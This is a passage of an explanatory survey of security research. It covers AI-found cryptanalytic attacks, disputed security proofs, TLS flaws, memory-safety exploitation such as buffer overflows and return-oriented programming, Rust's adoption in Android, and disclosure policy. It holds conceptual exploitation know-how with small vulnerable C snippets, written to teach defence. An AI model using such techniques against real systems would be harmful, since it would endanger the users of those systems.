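Researchers also attack weakened versions of ciphers. AES-128 applies the same scrambling operation, called a round, ten times. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on a seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attacker must choose 2^105 messages and have them encrypted under the victim's key, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion encryptions per second. Such a result still helps designers because it shows how many rounds separate the best attack from the full cipher. The model made a bigger advance on LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack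 on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds had needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, which leaves the other eleven rounds as LEA's safety margin.

The grading makes it easier to be fair to defenders. A cryptographer can accept both a cipher and an attack on it, and lower the cipher's estimated security by a few bits, whereas Sethumadhavan's Rev. B would reject a breakable defense.

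Even a partial break can end a design's chances of becoming a standard. HAWK, a signature scheme in a further NIST competition that opened in 2022, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find an attack that weakened it. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected number of steps to recover a private key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion steps per second, that would cut the time from 585 years to less than five minutes, though the steps are slower in practice and Green gives the running time as a few hours. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore its strength, but it would also remove most of the efficiency advantage over existing schemes that its designers were offering. Green now considers standardization very unlikely.

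The attack on HAWK used no fundamentally new mathematics. Green describes it as a more thorough application of well-known tools, which suggests that the human reviewers lacked time more than ideas. If so, AI models could make surviving a competition much better evidence of security than it was for SIKE, because they can do analysis that reviewers don't have time for. However, checking the models' work is a new bottleneck. The model found its AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct.

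The estimated number of steps needed to break a scheme reflects only the best known attack, so it can collapse overnight, as SIKE's did. It can also stay the same after an alarming discovery. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on such problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who had seen the work two weeks earlier, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need much less computation, and even those are infeasible.

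The discovery is that as the individual components of these lattices get larger, the difficulty of a quantum attack rises much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep their components at a fixed size and gain strength by using more of them, so the result does not directly weaken either standard. CIRG nevertheless expects improved versions of the attack soon. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards and asks NIST to standardize more designs based on different mathematics, even if they are slower.

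### What a security proof delivers

Cryptographers gain confidence in a scheme from security reductions as well as from failed attacks. A security reduction is a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a certain mathematical problem, so if the problem is hard, breaking the scheme is hard too.

Michael Rabin gave an early example in 1979. His scheme encrypts a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by a public number *N*, the product of two secret primes. Reading the message means finding a square root of that remainder. Suppose an analyst has a machine that finds such roots and wants to factor *N* = 77. The analyst secretly picks 10, squares it to get 100, and gives the machine the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The machine's answer can't depend on which of them the analyst picked. If it answers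 32, the analyst subtracts 10 to get 22 and finds the largest number that divides both 22 and 77, which is 11, one of the secret primes. The answer 45 likewise gives the other prime, 7. The answers 10 and 67 don't help, so the method works half the time, and the analyst can try again with another number. Breaking Rabin's scheme is therefore at least roughly as hard as factoring, which mathematicians have studied for about 350 years.

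Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that even with a security reduction, how hard the underlying problem is remains an open question. SIKE's proof is still correct, but the problem it relied on turned out to be easy. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme. They left open whether anyone could find one, and Claude Mythos Preview later did.

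Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes criticized security proofs in general in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007). They objected to the word "proof" because it leads engineers to expect more than a reduction provides. They also complained that many reductions are loose. Suppose a reduction turns any attack that takes *T* steps into a solution of the hard problem that takes 2^40 × *T* steps. If the hard problem takes 2^128 steps, the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2^88 steps. Users who read "provably secure" and choose keys for 128-bit security would have a guarantee 40 bits weaker than they think, although the scheme itself may well be stronger.

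Proofs can also be wrong. In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a method of preparing messages for encryption, along with a security argument that others relied on until Victor Shoup found a gap in it about seven years later. Even a correct proof covers only the kind of attacker it describes. Rabin's proof assumes an attacker who only listens. An attacker who can persuade the owner of the private key to decrypt chosen numbers can obtain the square roots needed to factor *N* by the method in the proof.

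Some theorists took the criticism badly. After an earlier version had circulated, Oded Goldreich wrote in 2006 that having to answer it felt ridiculous. The two sides disagree less about individual theorems than about how much engineers should rely on them. Loose reductions, mistakes and missing attackers are at least faults a careful reader can look for.

### TLS: from repair to design

A protocol can be insecure even if it uses a secure cipher. TLS, which protects connections between browsers and websites, combines ciphers, signatures and key agreement, and researchers repeatedly found faults in how it combined them.

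BEAST, published in 2011, exploited how TLS 1.0 chose the starting value for encrypting each message. An attacker who could run code in the victim's browser could predict the value and use it to test guesses about a secret cookie. Cryptographers had known of the weakness for about nine years, and TLS 1.1 had corrected it in 2006, but few sites had upgraded. Many sites responded to BEAST by switching to the RC4 cipher, which researchers broke in 2013. Lucky 13, published the same year, recovered text by measuring tiny differences in the time a server took to reject malformed messages. Programmers rewrote the code so that every rejection took equally long. In OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, the rewrite introduced a new, similar flaw, as Honeywell's corrections had in Multics.

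POODLE (2014) pushed browsers into falling back to SSL 3.0, a 1996 predecessor of TLS. Logjam (2015) pushed connections down to the weak keys that US export rules had required in the 1990s. Both attacks relied on old options that nobody had removed. Browser makers then removed them, which made connections safer only against attacks of those kinds. This was the "penetrate and patch" routine that Schell and Ranum had objected to.

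The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, invited researchers to analyze drafts of version 1.3 and corrected the flaws they found before release. With earlier versions, researchers had broken the design after its release. *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (2016), by Kenneth Paterson, one of the discoverers of Lucky 13, and Thyla van der Merwe, describes this change. Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and van der Merwe modeled one draft in Tamarin, a program that either finds an attack on a protocol or proves that none exists within the model. They found that a proposed way for users to identify themselves late in a resumed connection would let an attacker impersonate them, and the engineers changed the design before any real user was exposed.

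TLS 1.3 came out in August 2018 without RC4, the export keys or the constructions that BEAST and Lucky 13 exploited. The attacks deserve a good part of the credit, since they showed engineers what to remove and why partial repairs kept failing. But for several years attacks alone had produced only patches. The redesign also needed tools like Tamarin and a committee willing to delay publication until the analysis was done. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron still found a case that the proofs had left out, in which an attacker sends a party's own messages back to it, so that it is communicating with itself. It affects only an uncommon way of using the protocol.

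Websites have adopted TLS 1.3 fairly quickly for such a basic piece of the internet. By mid-2025, about three-quarters of the popular websites in SSL Pulse, a survey by the security company Qualys, supported it. Nearly all of them still accepted TLS 1.2 to support older devices.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies announced on December 2, 2026, that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

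Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly stated that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, and are not programming mistakes that a patch could correct. The companies added that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different principles, and are unrelated to the lattice papers of November 30. They did not name the affected methods, and they are withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses.

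Outsiders tried to infer the rest from the NSA's advice. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure most web connections that are not yet post-quantum, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA had told operators to look for every elliptic curve except two larger ones, yet it still allowed RSA as a stopgap. Bellovin, writing on SMBlog, reached much the same conclusion and took the treatment of RSA as a sign that the AI systems have made no progress on factoring. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already favored the same larger curves and RSA keys, so the list might look the same without any new attack. Valsorda also noticed that the NSA now accepts a combined old-and-new method that it had previously advised against, presumably because that method is the most widely available. The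 change is good evidence that the NSA is in a hurry, but it doesn't identify the weakness.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the public was left to work from "breadcrumbs". NIST named no algorithms in its only statement, and the experts who knew more had apparently promised to keep quiet. British officials confirmed that the discovery exists, according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), but the wider profession cannot examine the discovery.

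This is very different from how cryptographers chose AES. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their testing by arguing that systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, but this works best when other people can see the attempts. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, credits decades of open research and adversarial scrutiny for the strength of modern cryptography. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner and co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, accepts a delay in disclosing attacks on deployed systems but opposes slowing the research itself. How soon to publish an attack depends largely on whether anyone uses the broken system. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and published it the following month, with working code, because no one could be hurt. Publishing an attack on a cipher in daily use would help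 thieves before most organizations could replace the cipher. People who find software flaws usually give the maker some time before publishing for the same reason.

Replacing it is possible only because NIST had finished its new standards two years earlier. If the same weaknesses had come to light in 2015, the NSA would have had no standardized post-quantum method to recommend. The standards took eight years of public work, which began because of Shor's attack, even though no existing machine could carry it out on keys of a realistic size. In October 2025, Cloudflare reported that most of the web traffic people sent through its network already used post-quantum key agreement. The new findings have mainly sped up the transition. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

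Replacing signatures will take longer than replacing key agreement. A browser and a website can start using ML-KEM as soon as both support it, but Valsorda notes that signatures are secure only once a system has stopped trusting every vulnerable key. Until then, an attacker who can forge a signature under an old key does not need to break the new scheme.

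## Memory errors: decades of patches and the move to memory-safe languages

A sound cipher is little help if an attacker can read the memory of the program that runs it. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a memory error in OpenSSL, meaning that the program used a part of the computer's memory that it should not have. Without breaking the cryptography, an attacker could send a short message that overstated its own length, and the server would reply with up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to the message in memory, which sometimes included the website's private key.

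*Secure by Design* (2024), from Google's security engineers, dates the first report of memory errors to 1972, the year of Anderson's study for the Air Force. For most of the time since, programmers have fixed these errors one by one, while researchers have designed protections that other researchers then broke. Recently, some large companies have begun writing new code in languages that prevent most of these errors. Google has published several years of results from doing this in Android, its phone operating system.

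### Two errors and how Rust stops them

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered bytes. Programmers wrote most operating systems and browsers in C and C++, which let a program read or write at almost any position it calculates. Staying within the right part of memory is the programmer's job. This C code contains a buffer overflow:

```c
char name[8];          // room for 8 bytes
strcpy(name, input);   // copies all of input, however long it is
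```

If a user types 30 characters, the ones that don't fit overwrite whatever comes after `name` in memory. That often includes the return address, which is where the processor continues when the current function finishes. A user who chooses the characters carefully can send the processor somewhere else.

A use-after-free involves memory that the program has already given back:

```c
struct Account *a = new_account();   // a holds the account's position
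free(a);                             // other data may now use that memory
char *note = malloc(100);            // may get the same memory
read_input(note);                    // the user types into it
if (a->is_admin) open_vault();       // reads what the user typed
```

The last line still treats the memory as an account, so a user who types the right bytes becomes an administrator.

Rust, a language whose first stable version came out in 2015, stops the two errors in different ways. To prevent overflows, a Rust program compares each position in an array with the array's length:

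```rust
let name = [0u8; 8];
let c = name[i];       // the program stops here if i is 8 or more
```

Rust prevents use-after-free before the program ever runs. Every value has exactly one owner, and Rust frees the value's memory when the owner gives it up. The compiler, which translates the programmer's text into machine instructions, keeps track of this:

```rust
let a = Box::new(Account { is_admin: false });
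drop(a);                          // a gives up the account
if a.is_admin { open_vault(); }   // the compiler rejects this line
```

Other parts of the program can borrow a value without owning it. A borrow has to end before the owner frees the value, and nobody may change a value while someone else is borrowing it. The second rule catches a mistake that is easy to miss:

```rust
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
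let first = &scores[0];   // borrows the first score
scores.push(40);          // the compiler rejects this line
println!("{}", first);
```

Adding a fourth score may force the program to move the list to a larger block of memory, which would leave `first` pointing to memory the program has freed. A C++ compiler will usually accept the equivalent code.

Java and other older languages also prevent both errors, but unlike Rust, they rely on a garbage collector, which interrupts the program as it runs to search for unused values. These interruptions make garbage collection a poor fit for the lowest levels of an operating system.

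Some Rust code has to do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware or calling a function written in C. Programmers put this code in a block marked `unsafe` and are responsible for making sure it is safe. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Most of Rust's checks still apply inside them, and the label shows reviewers which code to examine most closely. Rust therefore offers something close to a certified defense against one class of flaw, provided the unsafe blocks and the compiler are correct.

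### Attacks and mitigations

In 1996, the hacker magazine *Phrack* published "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", which explained step by step how to exploit a buffer overflow. The attacker fills the buffer with machine instructions and keeps writing past its end until the input overwrites the function's return address with the address of the buffer. When the function finishes, the processor runs the attacker's instructions.

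Defenders responded with mitigations, which leave the flaw in place but make it harder to exploit. One is the stack cookie, a secret random number placed between the buffer and the return address. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the cookie, so the program can detect the overflow by checking the cookie before returning. This doesn't help if a flaw lets an attacker write directly to the return address. Another mitigation is non-executable memory, which stops the processor from running instructions in areas meant for data, so an attacker can't run instructions placed in a buffer.

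Attackers then reused instructions already in the program. At first they called whole functions from its libraries. In 2007 Hovav Shacham described return-oriented programming, which Herley and van Oorschot praised for refuting a general belief. Large programs contain thousands of short fragments that end in a return instruction, which takes the next address from the stack and jumps there. An attacker who has overwritten the stack can fill it with a list of addresses, so that each return instruction starts the next fragment. The first fragment might load a number, the second add to it and the third store the result. A large library usually contains enough fragments to perform any computation.

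An attacker has to know where these fragments are to use them. Address randomization, which a project called PaX introduced in 2001, loads parts of the program at different positions each time it runs. If there are 65,536 possible positions and a server restarts whenever a wrong guess crashes it, an attacker who makes 100 guesses a second can make that many guesses in about 11 minutes. Newer 64-bit machines have room for many more positions. With 268 million positions, making that many guesses at the same rate would take about a month. But the parts of a library usually move together, so an attacker who learns one address can calculate the rest. A flaw that reveals memory, like Heartbleed, can supply that address.

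Control-flow integrity, which Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed in 2005, checks where a program is about to jump and stops it if the destination is not on a list produced by analyzing the program. The list is necessarily approximate. If 200 places in a program call the same function, the list allows the function to return to any of them, although only one is correct at any moment. Microsoft built a coarse version into Windows in 2014. The following year, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that, in several real programs, even very precise lists left an attacker enough freedom to take control.

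In 2013 Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK*, compared these protections with stricter ones that companies had not adopted. The slowdowns come from different test programs, so they are only rough:

| Protection | Average slowdown | In wide use by 2013 | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | Yes | Reusing existing code |
| Address randomization, standard form | 0% | Yes | Learning an address |
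| Stack cookies | 0% | Yes | Writing directly to the return address |
| Shadow stack (a second copy of return addresses) | 5% | No | Changing another code address |
| Control-flow integrity with a shadow stack | 21% | No | Using the approximations in the list |
| Full memory safety added to C | 116% | No | None |

The last row is for two tools used together, SoftBound and CETS. For each pointer (a variable that holds a position in memory), they record which memory it may use and whether that memory is still in use. Their designers formally proved that the tools catch every memory error in a fully protected program, but a 10-second task would take nearly 22 seconds with them.

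A survey by Szekeres and colleagues found that protections that slowed programs by more than about 10% rarely came into wide use. Microsoft's prize for defense research set the limit at 5%. Many of the stricter protections also raised false alarms when a protected program used an older, unprotected library. One tool slowed programs by only 10% on average but still went unused, which the survey attributes to such problems. Academic researchers had already published defenses that were strong on paper, so a shortage of defense papers can't explain why users didn't have them.

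### What the breakable mitigations achieved

By 2013 attackers could defeat all three mitigations in common use. Contestants at public hacking contests had exploited Google's Chrome browser four times in 2012. A reviewer like Sethumadhavan's Rev. B would have rejected all three mitigations, but the makers of the major operating systems shipped them because they added almost no overhead and blocked the simplest attacks.

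The makers were probably right. In 2019 Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, reported that it had become uncommon for attackers to begin exploiting a flaw within 30 days of the company releasing a patch. He partly credited mitigations, though automatic updates may also explain part of the change. A mitigation that delays an attack by a few weeks is useful if most people install the patch in that time.

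Attack research led fairly directly to better mitigations. In 2020, Intel began selling processors with a built-in shadow stack, which it designed specifically to stop return-oriented programming. Szekeres and colleagues had thought it unrealistic to expect new hardware features. But such hardware leaves the underlying mistake in the program, and an attacker may exploit it without changing return addresses, for example by overwriting a variable that records whether the user is an administrator.

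Miller also reported that about 70% of the flaws Microsoft fixed each year were memory errors, and that this share had barely changed in twelve years. The figure is poor evidence that mitigations failed, though it is sometimes read that way. Mitigations make flaws harder to exploit without reducing their number, so the share could have stayed at 70% even if every attack had stopped working. The figure does show that programmers were still making memory errors about as often, relative to other mistakes, as they had a decade earlier.

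### Why changing only new code works

Google (2024) divides the industry's earlier efforts into repairing known flaws, adding mitigations and searching for unknown flaws. Much of the searching uses fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. These efforts helped, but they had to continue indefinitely, and heavily fuzzed programs still contained flaws. Around 2019 the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages, while leaving most existing code alone.

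Google argues that this can work even for a system with many millions of lines of C and C++, because flaws disappear from old code as people find and repair them, so a program's flaws are mostly in its newest parts. In Google's simulation, a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average. If every flaw is equally likely to disappear at any time, about two-thirds of those present at the start of a year are still there at the end, and half are gone after about 21 months.

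Suppose a program contains 900 undiscovered memory flaws. A third of them disappear each year, and new C++ code adds 300, so the total stays at 900. The table shows what happens if programmers begin writing half or all of their new code in Rust, assuming for simplicity that Rust code adds no memory flaws:

| Years after the change | All new code in C++ | Half in Rust | All in Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
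| 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 1 | 900 | 750 | 600 |
| 2 | 900 | 650 | 400 |
| 3 | 900 | 583 | 267 |
| 5 | 900 | 509 | 119 |

With all new code in Rust, the program loses 87% of its memory flaws in five years without anyone rewriting the old code. Rewriting it would also be a poor use of time. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. If 100,000 lines of new C++ would contain 100 flaws, writing them in Rust instead avoids about 100, while rewriting 100,000 lines of five-year-old C++ removes only about 14.

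The speed of the decline depends on how long flaws last. A large study of open-source programs by Alexopoulos and colleagues found longer lifetimes, which imply that five-year-old code has only 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. With those lifetimes, about 265 of the 900 flaws would remain after five years. Even this may be optimistic, because researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only after someone has found it, and undiscovered flaws may last much longer.

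Google's argument partly answers Ranum's objection to "penetrate and patch". According to Google, patching works on old code, but heavily attacked products never run out of flaws because programmers keep adding new ones elsewhere in the program. Rust prevents most of the new flaws, but people still have to find and repair the old ones.

### The results in Android

Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. A share can fall because people find more flaws of other kinds, but the number of memory flaws also fell. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. Google estimated 36 for 2024, a projection from the 27 known by September.

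These figures imply that Android had about 290 vulnerabilities of all kinds in 2019 and 150 in 2024. Flaws other than memory errors rose from about 70 to about 114. If memory errors had stayed at 223, that rise would have lowered their share only to about 66%, so most of the drop in their share came from a fall in the number of memory errors.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from Rust. Google first reported the decline in 2022, when its programmers were still adding far more C++ than Rust to Android. In 2024 they added about equal amounts of each. Yet memory flaws fell by a factor of about six between 2019 and 2024, almost as much as in the example of a team that stops writing unsafe code all at once. Android's programmers also write a lot of Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe, and Google says that its work to make the remaining C and C++ safer may have contributed.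 The steep fall suggests that this work helped quite a lot.

Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. An estimate based on one flaw is unreliable, and much of the Rust code is too new for people to have found all its flaws. But even if the true number were ten times higher, Rust would still have about 500 times fewer per line.

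Vander Stoep also reports that Rust has made development faster. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions and spend about 25% less time in code review. Google has to withdraw medium-sized and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but nobody assigned the work at random, and teams may choose Rust for projects that are easier to do well. Google is also an interested party, having given $1 million to the Rust Foundation. The speed figures are weaker evidence than the flaw counts, but they would matter a lot to a manager who doesn't care about security.

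### The VAX security kernel

Computer makers had tried before to sell systems that were secure by construction. In 1983 the US Defense Department published the Orange Book, the grading scale on which Multics earned its B2. For the highest grade, A1, a company had to prove mathematically that its design obeyed a formal model of the security rules. Digital Equipment Corporation conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and aimed for A1. It had a working prototype by 1984, began full tests with outside users in late 1989, and canceled the project in 1990.

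According to Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, the kernel was canceled because too few customers wanted it. Lipner was the manager responsible for canceling it, so he knew the reasons well but was also judging his own decision. The kernel passed its field tests, but it ran on aging hardware that many users shared, and during the years of development customers had begun moving to individual workstations. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in an office. Export controls would also have made the kernel hard to sell abroad.

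Other companies had similar trouble. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating. When Honeywell considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with the next grade down. Lipner's table lists 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, some of them for new versions of the same product. Four were at A1 and 61 were at the three lowest grades.

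Lipner adds that when independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, products that had passed a government evaluation did no better than others. This is evidence against the value of the evaluations, but it is little evidence about security kernels, because hardly any of the products contained one.

Rust succeeded where the VAX kernel failed partly because a company can adopt it gradually. Android's programmers can write a new component in Rust and connect it to the C++ around it. Most of Android was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google has funded tools that make the connection easier. A buyer of the VAX kernel had to accept a different system with fewer features before getting any benefit. The stricter protections for C were also hard to adopt gradually, though less so, because they worked properly only if every library used them.

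The proofs also differed in how much labor they took. In one early project, highly trained specialists verified between two and six lines of code per working day. At that rate, verifying the roughly 50,000 statements of the VAX kernel would have taken one person about 40 to 110 years, which helps explain why the Orange Book required proofs only about the design. A Rust compiler can check code automatically at every build because it proves much less. It rules out a class of mistakes, whereas the kernel's designers wanted to show that secret information could never reach the wrong person.

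Commercial buyers also did not want the kernel's main feature, which enforced military rules about security clearances, and a Navy experiment with secure messaging found a system based on those rules almost unusable. By contrast, no customer wants a buffer overflow, so Rust's designers did not have to persuade anyone to work differently to benefit from its protection.

### Where Rust came from and why companies adopted it

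Attack researchers had little to do with inventing Rust. Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, started it as a personal project in 2006. He has said he got the idea after a software crash disabled the elevator in his apartment building. Rust's treatment of memory draws on earlier programming-language research, including Cyclone, a safer dialect of C from 2002. Mozilla later sponsored the work because it wanted a fast and safe language to build browsers in.

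Researchers who studied attacks and mitigations did not expect this kind of solution. Szekeres and colleagues opened their survey by calling it "unrealistic" to rewrite vulnerable programs in safe languages, because billions of lines of C and C++ existed and operating systems needed low-level control. They considered Cyclone impractical for large programs because programmers would have to annotate their code. Rust reached its first stable release two years after the survey. Szekeres and colleagues were right that nobody would rewrite everything, but they did not consider leaving old code in place and writing only new code in a safe language.

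Attacks mattered much more in persuading companies to switch. ITPro's *Inside Google's "promising and pragmatic" approach to fixing software development's memory safety* reports Google's estimate that memory errors accounted for 75% of the flaws used in zero-day exploits. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has attributed two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in software written in memory-unsafe languages to memory errors. Without figures like these, companies would have found it difficult to justify training thousands of engineers in a new language. In 2024 the White House called on the technology industry to adopt memory-safe languages widely, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

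Records of real attacks have also guided repairs to old code. *Retrofitting Spatial Safety to Hundreds of Millions of Lines of C++* (2024) draws on a decade of exploits tracked by Project Zero, Google's team for studying zero-days. Of the exploits that used memory errors, 40% involved access outside the bounds of an object, like the overflow of `name`. Google expected the move to memory-safe languages to take years, so it also began adding bounds checks to its existing C++.

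Counting ordinary flaws and recording which ones criminals and spies were using was fairly unglamorous work, but it did more than any other attack research to get companies to switch to Rust. Return-oriented programming was a far more original discovery, and it led to better mitigations, but the case for Rust would have been almost as strong without it. A research community that rewards only novelty would undervalue the work of counting flaws.

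It is less clear whether the focus on attacks delayed the solution. Programming-language researchers worked on memory safety throughout the period, and the companies that might have funded it sooner had little reason to until internet attacks became common. The VAX kernel suggests that an earlier safe language would also have struggled if it had required a complete break with existing software.

### What memory safety leaves unsolved

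Old C and C++ code will remain in use for many years. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a single month's repairs, though the total doesn't show how many were for memory errors. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) lists 85 more repairs from December, including one for a memory error in a video decoder that could write outside its memory and let an attacker run code without the user doing anything. Google knew of no attacks using any of the 85 flaws.

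Mitigations are still useful for Rust code because its unsafe blocks can contain memory errors. The one potential vulnerability that Google found in Android's Rust code was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for decoding images. Google caught it before any public release. Even if it had shipped, attackers could not have exploited it on phones with Android's standard memory allocator, the software that hands out memory to programs. The allocator surrounds large pieces of memory with guard pages, which no program may touch, so the overflow would have caused a crash. Not every Android phone uses this allocator, and Google is working with other manufacturers to make it mandatory.

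A crash can also be harmful, because an attacker who can repeatedly trigger a failed bounds check in a server may make the service unavailable, even though the data is safe. More than 80% of the Android vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory errors. Rust will compile a program that doesn't ask for a password, sends a file to the wrong person or reveals a key through the time a calculation takes, because none of these mistakes breaks its memory rules.

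## Vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties: how breaking leads to fixing

Memory-safe languages still leave many flaws to find and fix, and the people who find them often have no connection to the company that made the product. Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a flaw, and security researchers have argued for decades about whom to tell and how soon. The company needs the details to write a fix, but attackers can use the same details against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

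### One flaw under four sets of rules

Suppose a researcher finds a buffer overflow in a library that decodes video. A small company maintains the library, and a phone maker builds it into phones that ten million people use. An attacker who knew about the flaw could take over a phone by sending it a video.

Under secrecy, the researcher tells nobody, or tells only the library's maker and promises never to publish. The maker can ignore the report because its customers won't know about it. Attackers learn nothing from the researcher, but one of them may find the flaw independently, and the phones will stay unprotected until somebody notices the attacks. A researcher who wants money can sell the flaw to an exploit broker, a dealer whose customers may prefer to use the flaw rather than have it fixed.

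Under full disclosure, the researcher posts the details at once on a public list such as Bugtraq. Phone owners can refuse videos from strangers, and the maker comes under immediate pressure. However, attackers start work on the same day as the maker. If they need a week to write an attack and the two companies need 60 days to deliver a patch, attackers can exploit every phone for more than seven weeks. Many people on Bugtraq accepted this risk because companies had ignored their private reports.

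Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports a vulnerability privately to the vendor and publishes it once a fix is ready, so the vendor usually controls the timing. Google's researchers worked this way for more than a decade. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months, and some vulnerabilities were never fixed.

Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's, therefore sets a fixed deadline of 90 days. If it reports the video flaw on March 1, it publishes the details on May 30 even if no fix exists. A maker that commits to releasing a fix within two weeks after the deadline can have a 14-day extension. If the maker releases a fix on April 20, the team publishes 30 days later to give people time to install it. The deadline is only seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Google has made exceptions in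 ten of 2,103 cases, and it kept Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, private for 216 days.

Even when the library's maker meets the deadline, each phone stays vulnerable until the phone maker has put the fix into an update and the owner has installed it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the phone maker's delay the "upstream patch gap". Since July 2025 the team has announced, within about a week of each report, which maker received it, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires. The phone maker in the example could see the notice in early March and ask for the fix. The notices contain no technical details, and Willis expects them to be of no real use to attackers. He concedes that they may bring unwelcome attention to makers who have nobody downstream to warn.

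### Whether publicity speeds up repairs

In a well-known 2010 study, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested whether disclosing flaws makes companies release patches faster. They combined records from CERT, a center that coordinates reports of flaws, and SecurityFocus, the site that hosted Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure multiplied a software maker's chance of releasing a patch on any given day by nearly two and a half. For a maker with a 1% chance each day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

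The result is hard to interpret, however, because the published flaws weren't chosen at random. In *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016), Derek Jones plotted data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora's team had shared, and found that makers fixed privately reported flaws sooner. He suspected that people tend to report the most severe flaws privately and that makers fix those first. After adjusting for severity, he concluded that private disclosure makes patches take about 35% longer, but he seems to have misread his model. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means an earlier patch. The coefficient for private disclosure is positive, as are those for severe flaws and open-source software, both of which Arora's team found makers patch sooner. The 35% therefore appears to favor private reports. The model doesn't support Arora's team,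 but it fits the data poorly, so it is only weak evidence against them.

Project Zero's record is more persuasive, because Google's researchers had first tried reporting flaws without a deadline. Between February 2015, when the team added a 14-day extension to its 90-day deadline, and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The team published the remaining 60, about 3%, with no patch available. It also reports that one company became 40% faster at fixing flaws over seven years and that another doubled how often it released security updates.

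Makers also got faster under the deadline. Schoen (2022) gives an average of 67 days to fix a flaw in 2019 and 54 in 2020, and the figures for individual makers imply about 52 in 2021. If each maker had received the same share of reports in 2021 as in 2019, the average would still have fallen to about 53, so a change in which companies received the reports doesn't explain the drop. The average for makers other than Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux fell from 63 days to 29, which accounts for most of the gain. Apple and Microsoft each improved by less than ten days, and Google became slightly slower.

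These figures don't show how companies treat reports from other researchers. Schoen warned that Project Zero's reports may get faster attention because companies trust them and know that publication will follow, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers credit greater transparency and responsible disclosure policies*. If a company has a fixed number of engineers, it may fix Project Zero's bugs faster partly by delaying fixes for bugs reported without a deadline. Project Zero is aware of this and encourages other researchers to set deadlines too.

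A released patch also doesn't protect users until it reaches their devices. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 flaws reported in 2026 that makers had fixed by November 3, after an average of 48 days. That average will rise as makers fix the slower cases. For 46 of the 57, the entry for when the first user's device received protection is "Unknown".

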